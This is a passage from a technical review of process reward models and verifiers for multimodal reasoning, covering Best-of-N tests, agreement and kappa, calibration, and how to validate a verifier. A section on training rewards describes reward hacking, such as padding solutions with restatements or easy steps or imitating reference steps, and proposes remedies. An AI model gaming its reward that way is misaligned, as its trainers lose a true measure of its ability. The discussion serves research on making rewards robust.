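where π is the share of solutions with that type of error. Suppose π is 0.2 for both circular logic and altered claims. The judge gives a low score to 60% of solutions with circular logic and to 5% of those without it. A low score then cuts the probability of no error from 0.80 to 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. For altered claims, the judge gives a low score to 20% of solutions with the error and to 15% of those without it. The same low score now leaves the probability at 0.12/0.16 = 0.75, because the judge can barely tell the two groups apart.

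BR2-PRM multiplies the nine probabilities to get the chance that a solution has no error of any type. This assumes that the nine judgments are independent, but the error types overlap. One false statement about circuits could lower the scores for empirical soundness, domain consistency and deception resistance, so the product would count the same mistake three times. Chan and colleagues planted roughly equal numbers of each error type in their test set, so a value of π estimated from it is unlikely to hold for real solutions.

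Even so, the method improved selection. It beat a plain average of the nine scores by up to 4.8 points on MMK12, a set of school-level science and mathematics questions, and it beat fixed reliability weights by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

### Best-of-N as an indirect test

Most of these results come from Best-of-N, in which a model writes N solutions and the verifier picks one. The test is popular because it needs only reference answers. Wang and colleagues used it with N = 8 to measure how much VisualPRM helps six models.

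| Model writing the solutions | Average without VisualPRM | Average with VisualPRM | Average gain | Gain on MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 29.5 | 37.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

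An 8-billion-parameter verifier improved a solver almost ten times its size. But every model gained less on MMMU, the university-level set, than it did on average, and the largest gained almost nothing there. Prompted judges did far worse than VisualPRM. With InternVL2.5-78B as the judge, InternVL2.5-8B's average rose only from 32.8 to 34.2, because the judge gave most solutions similar scores.

VisualPRM also raised the scores of six models by 3.5 to 8.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard, text-only science questions. Some of its gains on questions with images may therefore come from catching mistakes in the written working rather than from checking the figure.

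Wang and colleagues then compared VisualPRM with two alternatives that don't score steps. Majority voting picks the most common final answer and needs no verifier. The ORM was trained on nearly the same data, with all the steps joined into one. With eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM scored 2.4 points higher than voting and 1.5 points higher than the ORM. With 128 solutions, the gaps grew to 3.1 and 4.3 points. The ORM did worse with 128 solutions than with 64. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but also a wrong one that the verifier overrates.

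Later results are less favorable to PRMs. In the BayesianPRM experiments, voting over 16 solutions by InternVL3-8B averaged 54.32%, 0.64 points behind the ordinary PRM, and scored higher on two of the four benchmarks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was 0.05 points. Reports of Best-of-N gains should include voting as a comparison, because it may provide much of the improvement over a single solution without a verifier.

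Chan and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that Best-of-N accuracy reflects skill at finding errors. They compared each judge's score on PRMBench-V, their test set of planted errors, with its accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions to MMK12 questions. The correlation was 0.86 for each of two solvers.

That correlation comes from seven judges, and a standard calculation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.3 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. All seven are general-purpose models from three families, and larger models tend to be better at many things at once. MMK12 also supplied some of the questions in PRMBench-V. In the selection test, the judges scored whole solutions on the nine error types, so the correlation doesn't show that they graded individual steps well when choosing a solution.

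Picking better answers also doesn't prove that a verifier grades steps correctly, for two more basic reasons. First, best-of-N rewards any signal that correlates with right answers, including signals an ORM could use. If a verifier picks the solution that misreads the resistor, that counts as a success because its answer, 6 A, is correct. Second, the result depends only on the order of the solutions' scores. A verifier that added 0.3 to every step's score would pick the same solutions, even though it might now pass most of the wrong steps.

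The published results show quite clearly that detecting wrong steps and selecting the best solution are separate abilities. VisualPRM's Best-of-8 accuracy ranges from 35.9 to 41.1% depending on the rule that combines its step scores, while its score for detecting wrong steps stays at 62.0. BetaPRM's largest gain in selection, 3.37 points, came with a verifier whose score for detecting wrong steps fell from 61.54 to 60.97. BayesianPRM beat an ordinary PRM at detecting wrong steps by 2.44 points, but that comparison used a fixed cut-off of 0.8 for every verifier, which may favor a method designed to give lower scores.

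### Step scores as training rewards

Step scores can also be used to train the model that writes the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a question, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The verifier needs to be more reliable here than in Best-of-N. Best-of-N only chooses among solutions the model would have written anyway, but training can teach the model to produce whatever the verifier overrates.

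*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* identifies two problems that its training pipeline, URSA, must address. One is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at solving problems. For example, if a verifier gives high scores to steps that restate the question, a model can learn to restate it at length. The other is length bias, in which the reward depends on how many steps the solution has.

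Whether a reward favors long or short solutions depends on how it combines the step scores. If it adds them, ten vague steps at 0.6 total 6, while five good steps at 0.95 total 4.75. Taking the mean removes that advantage, but padding a difficult step with easy ones still raises the score. Taking the product or the minimum favors short solutions that leave the verifier little to mark down.

URSA's remedy is to use the step scores to judge the whole solution, which the paper calls "process-as-outcome modeling". The resulting method, PS-GRPO, outperformed GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares the rewards of several solutions to the same question. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemma3-12B by 8.4% and GPT-4o by 2.7% on average. Earlier training on about a million worked solutions also contributed to those two margins, so the comparison with GRPO is better evidence that the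 step rewards help.

Barrios and Jin take their step score F from CRYSTAL's comparison with reference steps. They argue that adding separate rewards for the answer and the steps lets a model do well by guessing and leaving the reasoning out. Their alternative, the Causal Process Reward, is

reward = a + bF if the answer is right, and 0.3bF if it is wrong,

where a is the bonus for a right answer and b is the weight on the steps. The table compares it with a simple sum, setting both a and b to 0.5 for illustration.

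| Solution | Simple sum | Causal Process Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right answer, F = 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answer, F = 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

With the same weights, a lucky guess gets the same score under either reward. Barrios and Jin call their reward multiplicative, but it differs only in multiplying by 0.3 when the answer is wrong. This discourages a different kind of reward hacking, in which the model writes steps that resemble the reference without solving the problem. It also gives less credit to a sound solution with a mistake in the last line.

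Barrios and Jin train the model in two phases. In the first, it trains on format and answers alone. The second adds the step reward at a lower learning rate, starting with questions that have short reference solutions and moving to longer ones. When the answer and step rewards pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions, they remove the conflicting part of each update. They report that this schedule raised Match F1 by 32% and that additive rewards failed.

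Match F1 is a poor measure of success here because the training reward makes a simpler version of the same comparison, using only the wording of the steps. A solution that misreads both resistors as 4 Ω but still answers 6 A would receive the full bonus for its answer and probably most of the reward for its steps.

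## Measuring how accurate a verifier is

Ranking solutions and rewarding models with a verifier both depend on it judging steps correctly. Researchers test this by comparing its judgments with human labels for the same steps. High overall agreement can be misleading when most steps are correct, because a verifier can agree with people on more than 90% of steps and still miss most of the wrong ones.

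### The check on BMMR-Verifier

Xi and colleagues collected 50,000 reasoning chains from Gemini 2.5 Flash and three families of open-weight models, and had GPT-4o mark each step "+" or "-". College students from various subjects then marked 1,000 of these chains, chosen at random, in the same way. The table shows how often BMMR-Verifier agreed with GPT-4o and with the students.

| Compared with | Agreement on steps | Agreement on responses |
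|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.21% | 91.67% |
| College students | 93.71% | 95.00% |

The first column compares marks one by one. The second compares the average mark over all the steps of a response. Xi and colleagues don't say how close two averages must be to count as agreement.

Agreement with the students is the most important measure, but the 93.71% figure is hard to interpret because neither the paper nor its appendix reports what share of the steps the students marked wrong, how often two students agreed about the same step, or how the results varied by discipline. The paper also omits how often GPT-4o agreed with the students, which would show whether a prompted judge could have done the job without training.

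The 95% for whole responses is even harder to interpret. Suppose the students followed the annotators' guide when judging responses, passing a response only if every step was correct and the final answer matched the reference. A program that checked only the final answer would disagree with the students only on responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, apart from any errors in matching answers to the reference. If those responses made up 5% of the sample, the program could ignore the reasoning steps and still reach 95% agreement.

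### What 93.7% agreement can hide

Suppose people mark 1,000 steps and find 100 of them wrong. A verifier that agrees with their marks on 93.7% of the steps disagrees on 63. The table shows three ways those 63 disagreements could be split between correct and wrong steps, along with a verifier that approves every step.

| Verifier | Wrong steps missed | Sound steps flagged | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Macro F1 |
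|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 63 | 0 | 93.7% | 37% | 100% | 0.51 | 75 |
| Balanced | 32 | 31 | 93.7% | 68% | 97% | 0.65 | 82 |
| Strict | 0 | 63 | 93.7% | 100% | 93% | 0.73 | 86 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 47 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags, and specificity is the share of sound steps that it does not flag. The lenient verifier misses nearly two-thirds of the wrong steps and the strict one misses none, yet both have the same agreement score.

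Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each mark. If the students and the verifier both mark 90% of steps correct, they agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 93.7% gives a kappa of 0.65. If both mark half the steps correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.87. BMMR-Verifier's result could therefore be very good or fairly ordinary, depending on the share of steps marked correct, which nobody has published.

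Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case belongs to one class. Two researchers rechecked 100 of the planted errors in PRMBench-V and agreed on 94, but Chan and colleagues left out kappa on the grounds that almost all the errors were valid and it would have been misleadingly low. If each researcher had accepted 97 of the 100, chance agreement would be 94.2% and kappa would be slightly below zero. But a low kappa would have been informative, since a sample with hardly any invalid cases can't show whether two people would recognize one. Adding some cases known to be invalid and counting how many each person rejects would fix this better than leaving out kappa.

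Small error rates also add up over a chain. If a verifier is right about 93.71% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it grades every step of a ten-step chain correctly 0.9371¹⁰ = 52% of the time. For a chain of 21 steps, about the average in ProJudgeBench, this falls to 26%. Real mistakes probably cluster in difficult chains, which would leave more chains with no mistakes, so these figures are somewhat too low. They are compatible with 95% agreement on responses, because one mistake in ten steps barely changes an average.

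False alarms are the biggest problem when flawed chains are rare. If a chain is flagged whenever any of its steps is flagged, the balanced verifier from the table flags about 77% of ten-step chains with one wrong step, but also about 30% of those with no wrong steps. If 10 of 100 chains with right answers are flawed, it correctly flags about 8 and wrongly flags 27, so fewer than one in four flags is correct. That share falls further as models improve and flawed chains become rarer, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

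Agreement, kappa and F1 depend on the share of wrong steps in the sample. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on it directly, so they transfer better between sets of reasoning chains, provided the mistakes are about equally hard to spot.

### Tests on mistakes that models make themselves

Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench from 2,866 solutions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open-weight models. The questions come from four mathematics sets and MMMU. Annotators who could see the image and the true answer gave 26,950 labels: 16,585 correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral.

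Without the neutral steps, a verifier that approves everything is right 68% of the time. Macro F1 shows how little that means. The F1 score for a class is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

so approving everything scores 81 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro F1 of 41. Guessing scores about 50.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest in the original tests, at 62.3. VisualPRM scored 62.0, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 60.5 and GPT-4o 60.3. Most of the open-weight models scored close to chance. Wang and colleagues read some of these models' judgments and found that the models tended to praise each step and mark it correct.

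InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. If both scores come from the same set of steps, they imply that it flagged about 14% of the incorrect steps and about 13% of the correct ones. Its marks therefore gave almost no information about which steps were wrong, which is a worse result than its leniency alone would suggest.

Even 62 is a modest score. A verifier that scores 62 and flags about as many steps as are actually wrong would catch 48% of the wrong steps and flag 24% of the correct ones. It would agree with the annotators on 67% of steps, slightly less often than a verifier that approves every step and so finds no mistakes.

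ProJudgeBench is larger, with 50,118 step labels, and its main measure is accuracy. Ai and colleagues define accuracy only in words, as how often a judge is right about whether a step is correct, so it appears to be the share of all steps that the judge marks correctly. They don't say how they count missing or unreadable marks, but these probably count as errors, because some judges scored far below 50%.

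Here too, the score to beat is that of a judge that approves everything, 78.4%.

| Judge | Step accuracy | Error type identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 44.9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 78.9% | 17.1% |
| Approves everything | 78.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 72B | 77.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.5% | 35.5% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 66.7% | 13.5% |

Only two of the untrained judges were more accurate than the one that approves every step, and InternVL2.5-38B was ahead by just half a point. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored six points lower than InternVL2.5-38B on accuracy but named the right type of error twice as often. Gemini is probably the better choice for finding mistakes, despite its false alarms. Its accuracy is lower because sound steps outnumber wrong ones by almost four to one.

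The judges were also given the correct final answer and instructed to solve the problem first, using the answer as a hint. The six annotators worked from full reference solutions. Ai and colleagues had some solutions labeled twice to measure agreement between annotators but don't publish the result, so it is unclear how close 85.1% is to human performance.

### Tests on planted mistakes

PRMBench-V, the set of 8,163 cases into which GPT-4o inserted errors, uses a much harsher measure called strict accuracy, which credits a judge for a case only if it flags every wrong step and no others. Of the models Chan and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 34%. GPT-4o scored 27% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 2%. A judge that approved every step would score zero, because every case contains an error.

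The judges did better when scored with partial credit. For most models, precision and recall were around 60%, and precision was usually higher. This means the share of planted errors a judge missed was usually larger than the share of its flags that were wrong.

Two trained PRMs, URSA-RM-8B and MM-PRM, scored only 16% and 14%, even though Chan and colleagues helped them by flagging exactly as many of the PRM's lowest-scored steps as there were wrong steps in each case. Picking a step at random in a nine-step solution with one wrong step would succeed 11% of the time. One likely reason for the low scores is that many PRMs estimate whether the solution so far can still succeed. Every step after a planted error continues a flawed solution, so one of those steps may get a lower score than the error itself.

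For *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions, this time for science, mathematics and commonsense questions with images. The benchmark has 9,745 instances across several tasks. Three annotators checked whether the inserted mistakes in 300 instances were valid, and their agreement rate was above 95%.

In the task closest to step grading, a judge receives the correct answer and must find every wrong step. The score is macro F1, as in VisualProcessBench, and several judges have been tested on both.

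| Judge | VisualProcessBench: models' own mistakes | MPBench: planted mistakes, true answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 50.8 | 28.2 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 | 56.9 |

All but one model did better on MPBench, and the two strongest gained 13 to 14 points. The exception, InternVL2.5-38B, scored far below the 50 of random guessing at finding all the errors. Yet it had the best score of any model at finding only the first error, with 55.3 compared with 51.2 for GPT-4o and 9.1 for random guessing. A judge that flags nearly everything after the first mistake could produce this pattern, but Xu and colleagues don't examine it.

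MPBench would probably have been even easier if Xu and colleagues had not filtered it. They used Gemini to score the steps and removed cases where it distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones too clearly.

Another of its tasks asks the judge to pick the best of five solutions. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 85.2 on this task, about the same as GPT-4o's 85.3, although it scored 51.3 at finding wrong steps, little better than chance. One of the five solutions was always the original reference solution and the other four were written by models, so a judge might have recognized the reference by its style.

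### How 94% and 62 can both be right

Much of the contrast between these results comes from the measures, since a low strict accuracy and a high agreement rate can describe nearly the same performance. Most cases in PRMBench-V have nine steps or fewer. If a judge's mistakes are independent, one that grades all nine steps correctly 34% of the time is right about roughly 89% of individual steps. By the same calculation, BMMR-Verifier's 89.21% agreement with GPT-4o would become about 36% over nine steps.

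Even allowing for class balance, BMMR-Verifier very likely graded its chains better than VisualPRM graded those in VisualProcessBench. If the verifier flags about as many steps as the students do, 93.7% agreement would correspond to a macro F1 of 62 or less only if no more than about 4% of the steps in the BMMR sample were wrong. A share that low is hard to believe, because the models that wrote the chains answer fewer than half of BMMR-Eval's questions correctly, and a solution with one wrong step often has several.

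Access to a reference solution is the most likely reason. BMMR-Verifier can check each step against a worked solution, whereas VisualPRM has only the image and the question. MPBench and ProJudgeBench supply only the final answer. None of these studies tests one verifier on the same chains with and without a reference, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Planted mistakes can also be easier to find than natural ones. GPT-4o inserts them into otherwise correct solutions, whereas a model that misunderstands a question may write ten consistent steps that are all wrong. But planted mistakes can still be hard to find, since PRMBench-V includes errors designed to look right and doesn't give its judges the true answer. The gains in the table above could come from the planting, from supplying the true answer or from easier questions, and the published results can't separate these causes.

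BMMR-Verifier may agree with the students because both tend to judge a whole chain of reasoning by its final answer. The guide's first step for annotators is to compare the response's conclusion with the reference, and the verifier's training labels derive from final answers. If both mark down chains that end wrong and approve chains that end right, they would agree often, but their agreement would be little evidence of how accurately the verifier grades flawed chains with right answers.

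An easy way to test whether reading the steps makes a verifier more accurate is to compare it with a trivial verifier that marks every step "+" if the final answer is right and "-" if it is wrong. On the emotion-recognition responses that Cheng and colleagues graded with GPT-4o, the trivial verifier would have matched about 94% of the marks when the prediction was right and 65% when it was wrong. If the trivial verifier had scored close to 93.7% on the BMMR sample, the actual verifier's reading of the steps would have added almost nothing.

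### Scores from older judges

The judges in these tests date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, even in PRMBench-V, which appeared in July 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger than the Gemini versions tested, yet by September 2026 it had fallen far down the Vals AI table for MMMU-Pro. Scores of 62 or 34% therefore describe earlier judges and shouldn't be taken as limits on late-2026 models.

Newer judges should do better, because judging has generally improved with model strength. On ProJudgeBench, the InternVL2.5 models with 8, 26 and 38 billion parameters scored 25.6%, 66.7% and 78.9%. But newer models also write the solutions being judged, and their mistakes are probably rarer and harder to spot. Ai and colleagues found that large judges did well on small models' solutions and small judges did badly on large models' solutions. So a judge no stronger than the model it grades may not do much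 better in 2026 than GPT-4o did in 2025.

### Whether the scores work as probabilities

Turning a PRM's scores into "+" and "-" marks discards some information. If a verifier is calibrated, about 80% of the steps it scores 0.8 turn out well. An evaluator who sets a threshold or averages scores needs to know how far from calibrated the verifier is.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* measures verifier accuracy on four sets of questions with images. It compares the verifier's score for each step with the success rate, which is the share of 16 continuations from that step that reached the right answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the success rate. Expected calibration error groups steps with similar scores and averages the gap between score and success rate across the groups.

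| Verifier | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 |

Lower is better for both measures. An ordinary PRM's scores were off by about 26 points on average. A version of the Brier score that targets overestimates was nearly as high as the full one, so most of the error came from scores that were too high. Giving every step a score of 0.5 would produce a Brier score no worse than 0.25. BetaPRM did slightly worse than the ordinary PRM, even though *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduced it to show when a score can be trusted.

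These figures measure whether a score predicts success, not whether the step is correct. The step that misreads the resistors still leads to the correct answer of 6 A almost every time, so a perfectly calibrated PRM would give it a score near 1. Anyone who wants to use scores to find wrong steps should repeat the comparison with human labels instead of success rates.

### A procedure for validating a verifier

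The reasoning chains used to validate a verifier should come from the models and questions it will grade. Including solvers from more than one model family is worthwhile, because a verifier tested only on solutions from its own family may appear more accurate than it is. Ai and colleagues found that InternVL judges were more accurate on solutions from their own family.

A simple random sample wastes labels, since most of the chains in it may be sound. A better method is to run the verifier first, then sample separately from the chains it flags and the chains it passes. Suppose a model produces 10,000 chains with correct answers, and the verifier flags 2,000 of them. People then label 200 flagged chains and 200 passed ones.

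| Group | Chains | Labeled | Flawed among those labeled | Estimated flawed in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Passed | 8,000 | 200 | 8 | 320 |

An estimated 1,520 chains are flawed and the verifier flags 1,200 of them, so its sensitivity is 79%. It passes 7,680 of the 8,480 sound chains, so its specificity is 91%. Labeling only the flagged chains would have shown that 60% of the flags are right, but not how many flawed chains the verifier misses.

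The estimate of sensitivity is still rough. Eight flawed chains out of 200 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 8%, which puts sensitivity anywhere from 65% to 88%. Extra labels are most useful in the passed group, where each flawed chain in the sample represents 40 others. Chains with wrong answers need a separate sample because their mistakes are easier to spot, and including them could hide poor performance on flawed chains with right answers.

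At least two people who know the subject should mark each reasoning chain independently. They should see the image and a reference solution but not the verifier's marks, and they should start with written rules for neutral steps, self-corrections and mistakes carried over from earlier steps. Hiding the end of the chain until they have marked the earlier steps would reduce the influence of the final answer. A third person can settle disagreements, but the evaluator should report how often the first two agreed beforehand. If people agree on only 90% of steps, a verifier that matches the labels on 89% is doing about as well as those labels can measure.

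Having two people mark all 400 chains is affordable. If each chain has ten steps, their 8,000 marks would cost about $430 at the rate Wang and colleagues paid for VisualProcessBench. Specialists in university subjects might cost several times as much.

The most useful results to publish are the numbers of wrong steps flagged, wrong steps missed, sound steps flagged and sound steps passed. Readers can work out agreement, kappa, F1, sensitivity and specificity from these four counts. The same counts for whole chains show whether the verifier can find flawed chains with right answers. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole chains. Mistakes within a chain tend to occur together, so treating each step as independent makes the intervals too narrow.

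A report of a verifier's accuracy should include results for two trivial verifiers, one that approves every step and one that gives every step the same verdict as the final answer. It should also state the threshold for flagging a step, which the evaluator should choose on chains outside the test set. Wang and colleagues mention a threshold for VisualPRM without giving its value. Unreadable outputs should stay in the counts, since excluding them would raise the measured accuracy of a verifier that fails on the hardest chains.

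Sensitivity and specificity also make it possible to correct the verifier's own estimate of how many chains are flawed. If it flags a share f of the chains, the true share is approximately

(f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example above, f is 20% and the formula gives 15%, which matches the 1,520 flawed chains in 10,000. Suppose the verifier then flags 12% of the right-answer chains from a newer model. The formula estimates that just under 4% of those chains are flawed, so about three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. This correction assumes that the verifier is as accurate on the new model's chains as on the old ones, which only a fresh sample of human labels can confirm.

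## Why verifiers err on university-level questions with images

A verifier that grades school geometry well may still do badly on a graduate circuit problem, because it has to follow more difficult reasoning, know the subject and read the figure. The people who label the steps used to test it face the same difficulties, so some of the verifier's apparent mistakes are labeling errors.

### Harder problems

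In ProJudgeBench, Ai and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 judged 80.2% of steps correctly on high-school problems but only 56.2% on problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. Part of this drop may occur because models make more mistakes on harder problems, so even a judge that approved every step would be less accurate on them.

The mix of correct and wrong steps probably doesn't fully explain Gemini 2.0's score of 56.2%. A judge that approved everything would score that low only if 44% of the steps were wrong, about twice the share in ProJudgeBench as a whole. If the actual share was lower, Gemini 2.0 either rejected more sound steps than it caught wrong ones or failed to return usable marks for many steps. A judge that can't follow a difficult derivation can easily reject sound steps. Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, which leave more room for both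 kinds of failure.

Ai and colleagues also found that small models judge the solutions of large ones badly. GPT-4o correctly judged 84.3% of the steps written by MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small open-weight model, while MiniCPM correctly judged only 15.7% of GPT-4o's. This pair exaggerates the effect because MiniCPM was hardly working as a judge. It scored 23.3% on the whole test set, far below what it would have scored by approving everything. Comparing two competent judges of different strength would better show how capable a judge needs to be.

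A stronger judge can reduce these errors, but none is available when grading the strongest model. A reference solution helps more in that case. Without one, the judge can write its own solution before grading, as Ai and colleagues trained theirs to do.

### Subject knowledge

To spot the error in a step such as "the nitro group donates electrons to the ring", a judge has to know that a nitro group withdraws them, because arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. Ai and colleagues measured how often judges correctly identified the type of each mistake, and the judges did poorly on knowledge errors.

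| Judge | Reasoning errors | Knowledge errors | Misread figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.7% | 12.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 72B | 40.1% | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 18.0% | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B after training | 54.0% | 15.1% | 31.0% |

No judge identified more than 18% of the knowledge errors. These rates understate how often judges detect errors, since a judge that flags a false fact but classifies it as a reasoning error gets no credit. Training InternVL2.5-8B on GPT-4o's labels brought its rate for knowledge errors close to GPT-4o's but not above it, as one would expect if the labels leave out the mistakes GPT-4o misses.

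The results by discipline seem to suggest the opposite. Qwen 72B correctly judged 84.1% of steps in biology and 77.1% in physics, while InternVL2.5-38B correctly judged 81.2% in chemistry and 73.1% in mathematics. Ai and colleagues suggest that biology and chemistry are easier to judge because they depend more on facts and rules. But knowledge errors are also more prominent in those two subjects, and judges rarely identify them, so the high accuracy may come mostly from approving correct steps. The share of wrong steps in each subject would show whether this is true, but Ai and colleagues don't report it.

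Their problems come from schools and competitions, so VisualProcessBench is a better source for university material. It includes 267 solutions to MMMU questions. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and VisualPRM all scored lowest on these solutions. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) later tested newer judges and their own trained verifier, EVPV-PRM. The table gives macro F1 scores.

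| Verifier | Tested in | MMMU part | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| VisualPRM | 2025 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 63.3 | 67.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 2026 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2026 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| EVPV-PRM | 2026 | 68.9 | 67.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about five points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on both the MMMU part and the whole set, so the gap between the two scores stayed at 3.8 points. This is not firm evidence of a persistent weakness, because the gap reversed for two other models between the two teams' tests. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 1.3 points lower on the MMMU part than on the whole set in 2025, but 2.2 points higher in 2026. GPT-4o mini also went from a deficit to a small lead. The solutions were the same both times, so the reversals must come from differences in the prompt,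 the model version or the scoring.

The safest reading is that university questions lower a verifier's score by a few points at most on this test set. The rest of the set is mathematics, some of it very hard, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth of knowledge from that of difficulty. It also can't show which subjects cause trouble, because MMMU covers 30 subjects and 267 solutions would average only about nine per subject.

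EVPV-PRM's results suggest that the deficit isn't inevitable. When it chose among eight solutions by InternVL2.5-8B, accuracy on MMMU rose by 11.6 points, compared with 4.0 points for VisualPRM. EVPV-PRM's training data covered only geometry and tables, so it probably didn't gain this advantage by learning more university subjects.

For knowledge errors themselves, the natural remedy is to give the judge the facts, in a reference solution or from a textbook.

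### Reading the figure

The clearest evidence that verifiers misread figures comes from *TIM-PRM*, in which Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled VisualPRM's mistakes on VisualProcessBench and sorted 57 of them by cause, by hand. In 20 cases (35%), VisualPRM accepted a step that misdescribed the image. In another 8 (14%), it failed to flag a false fact or formula. In 25 cases, it gave a low score to a sound first or last step, which Kuang and colleagues attribute to its Monte Carlo training labels.

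With only 57 cases, the true share of misread figures could be from about 24% to 48%. That is still much larger than the share of knowledge errors, but the questions are mostly mathematical, so there are fewer facts to get wrong.

Prompted judges detected misread figures at low rates in ProJudgeBench, which suggests that they have the same weakness. Ai and colleagues also compared the mistakes that two models make as solvers with those they detect as judges. Both models often misread figures and rarely caught such misreadings. They also made many calculation errors, but caught a good share of such errors when judging. A model can redo a calculation from the text of the step, but to check a reading it has to read the figure again, and it may get the same wrong value.

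The PRMBench-V results differ slightly in that scores were low on most types of error, not only on misperceptions. On planted misperceptions, Chan and colleagues measured a strict accuracy of 30% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20% for GPT-4o, and 15% and 18% for the two trained PRMs. GPT-4o did worse on contradictions of established fact (14%) and missing conditions (15%). Planted misperceptions may be easier to find than natural ones, since traces of the true value may remain in the text.

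### Testing whether a verifier uses the image

A verifier can score fairly well without looking at the figure, by catching algebra errors and approving everything else. An evaluator can test for this by changing the figure and leaving the text alone. For example, the step "the resistors are 6 Ω and 3 Ω" is correct for the original circuit, but the verifier should reject it if the new figure shows different values.

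| Change to the figure | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Gray it out | Falls toward neutral, since nothing supports the reading |
| Swap in a bar chart from another question | Falls |
| Change the 6 to a 4 | Falls |
| Change the supply from 12 V to 9 V | Stays the same |
| Redraw the circuit in a different font | Stays the same |

A verifier that ignores the image gives the same score after every change. The first two changes are easy to make but don't test much, because a verifier can distinguish a bar chart from a circuit without reading any numbers. Changing one label is a far better test of whether it reads the image. The last two changes are controls to detect a verifier whose score changes whenever anything in the image changes.

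The resistor question allows an even stricter version. Two 4 Ω resistors in parallel also draw 6 A from a 12 V supply, so an evaluator can draw both circuits and pair each with two solutions, one with the resistors read as 6 Ω and 3 Ω and one with both read as 4 Ω. All four pairs have the right final answer, but only two have the correct reading. A verifier that relies on the answer will pass all four, and one that marks the readings at random will get all four right only one time in 16.

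*RelPRM* (2026) uses edits of this kind to train a verifier. Its scenes are structured, so a program can recompute whether a step is still true after each edit. The verifier learns to change its score when the truth of the step changes and to keep it steady when the edit is irrelevant. The method requires figures that a program can represent, so it suits circuits much better than tissue samples.

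Cruder tests have covered far more models. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score whole responses from 1 to 10, first with the right image and then with a black image or an unrelated one. If the score falls from y to ŷ, the sensitivity to the change is

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1),

and it is zero if the score doesn't fall. A drop from 9 to 7 gives 0.25, and a drop from 9 to 1 gives 1.

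| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 |

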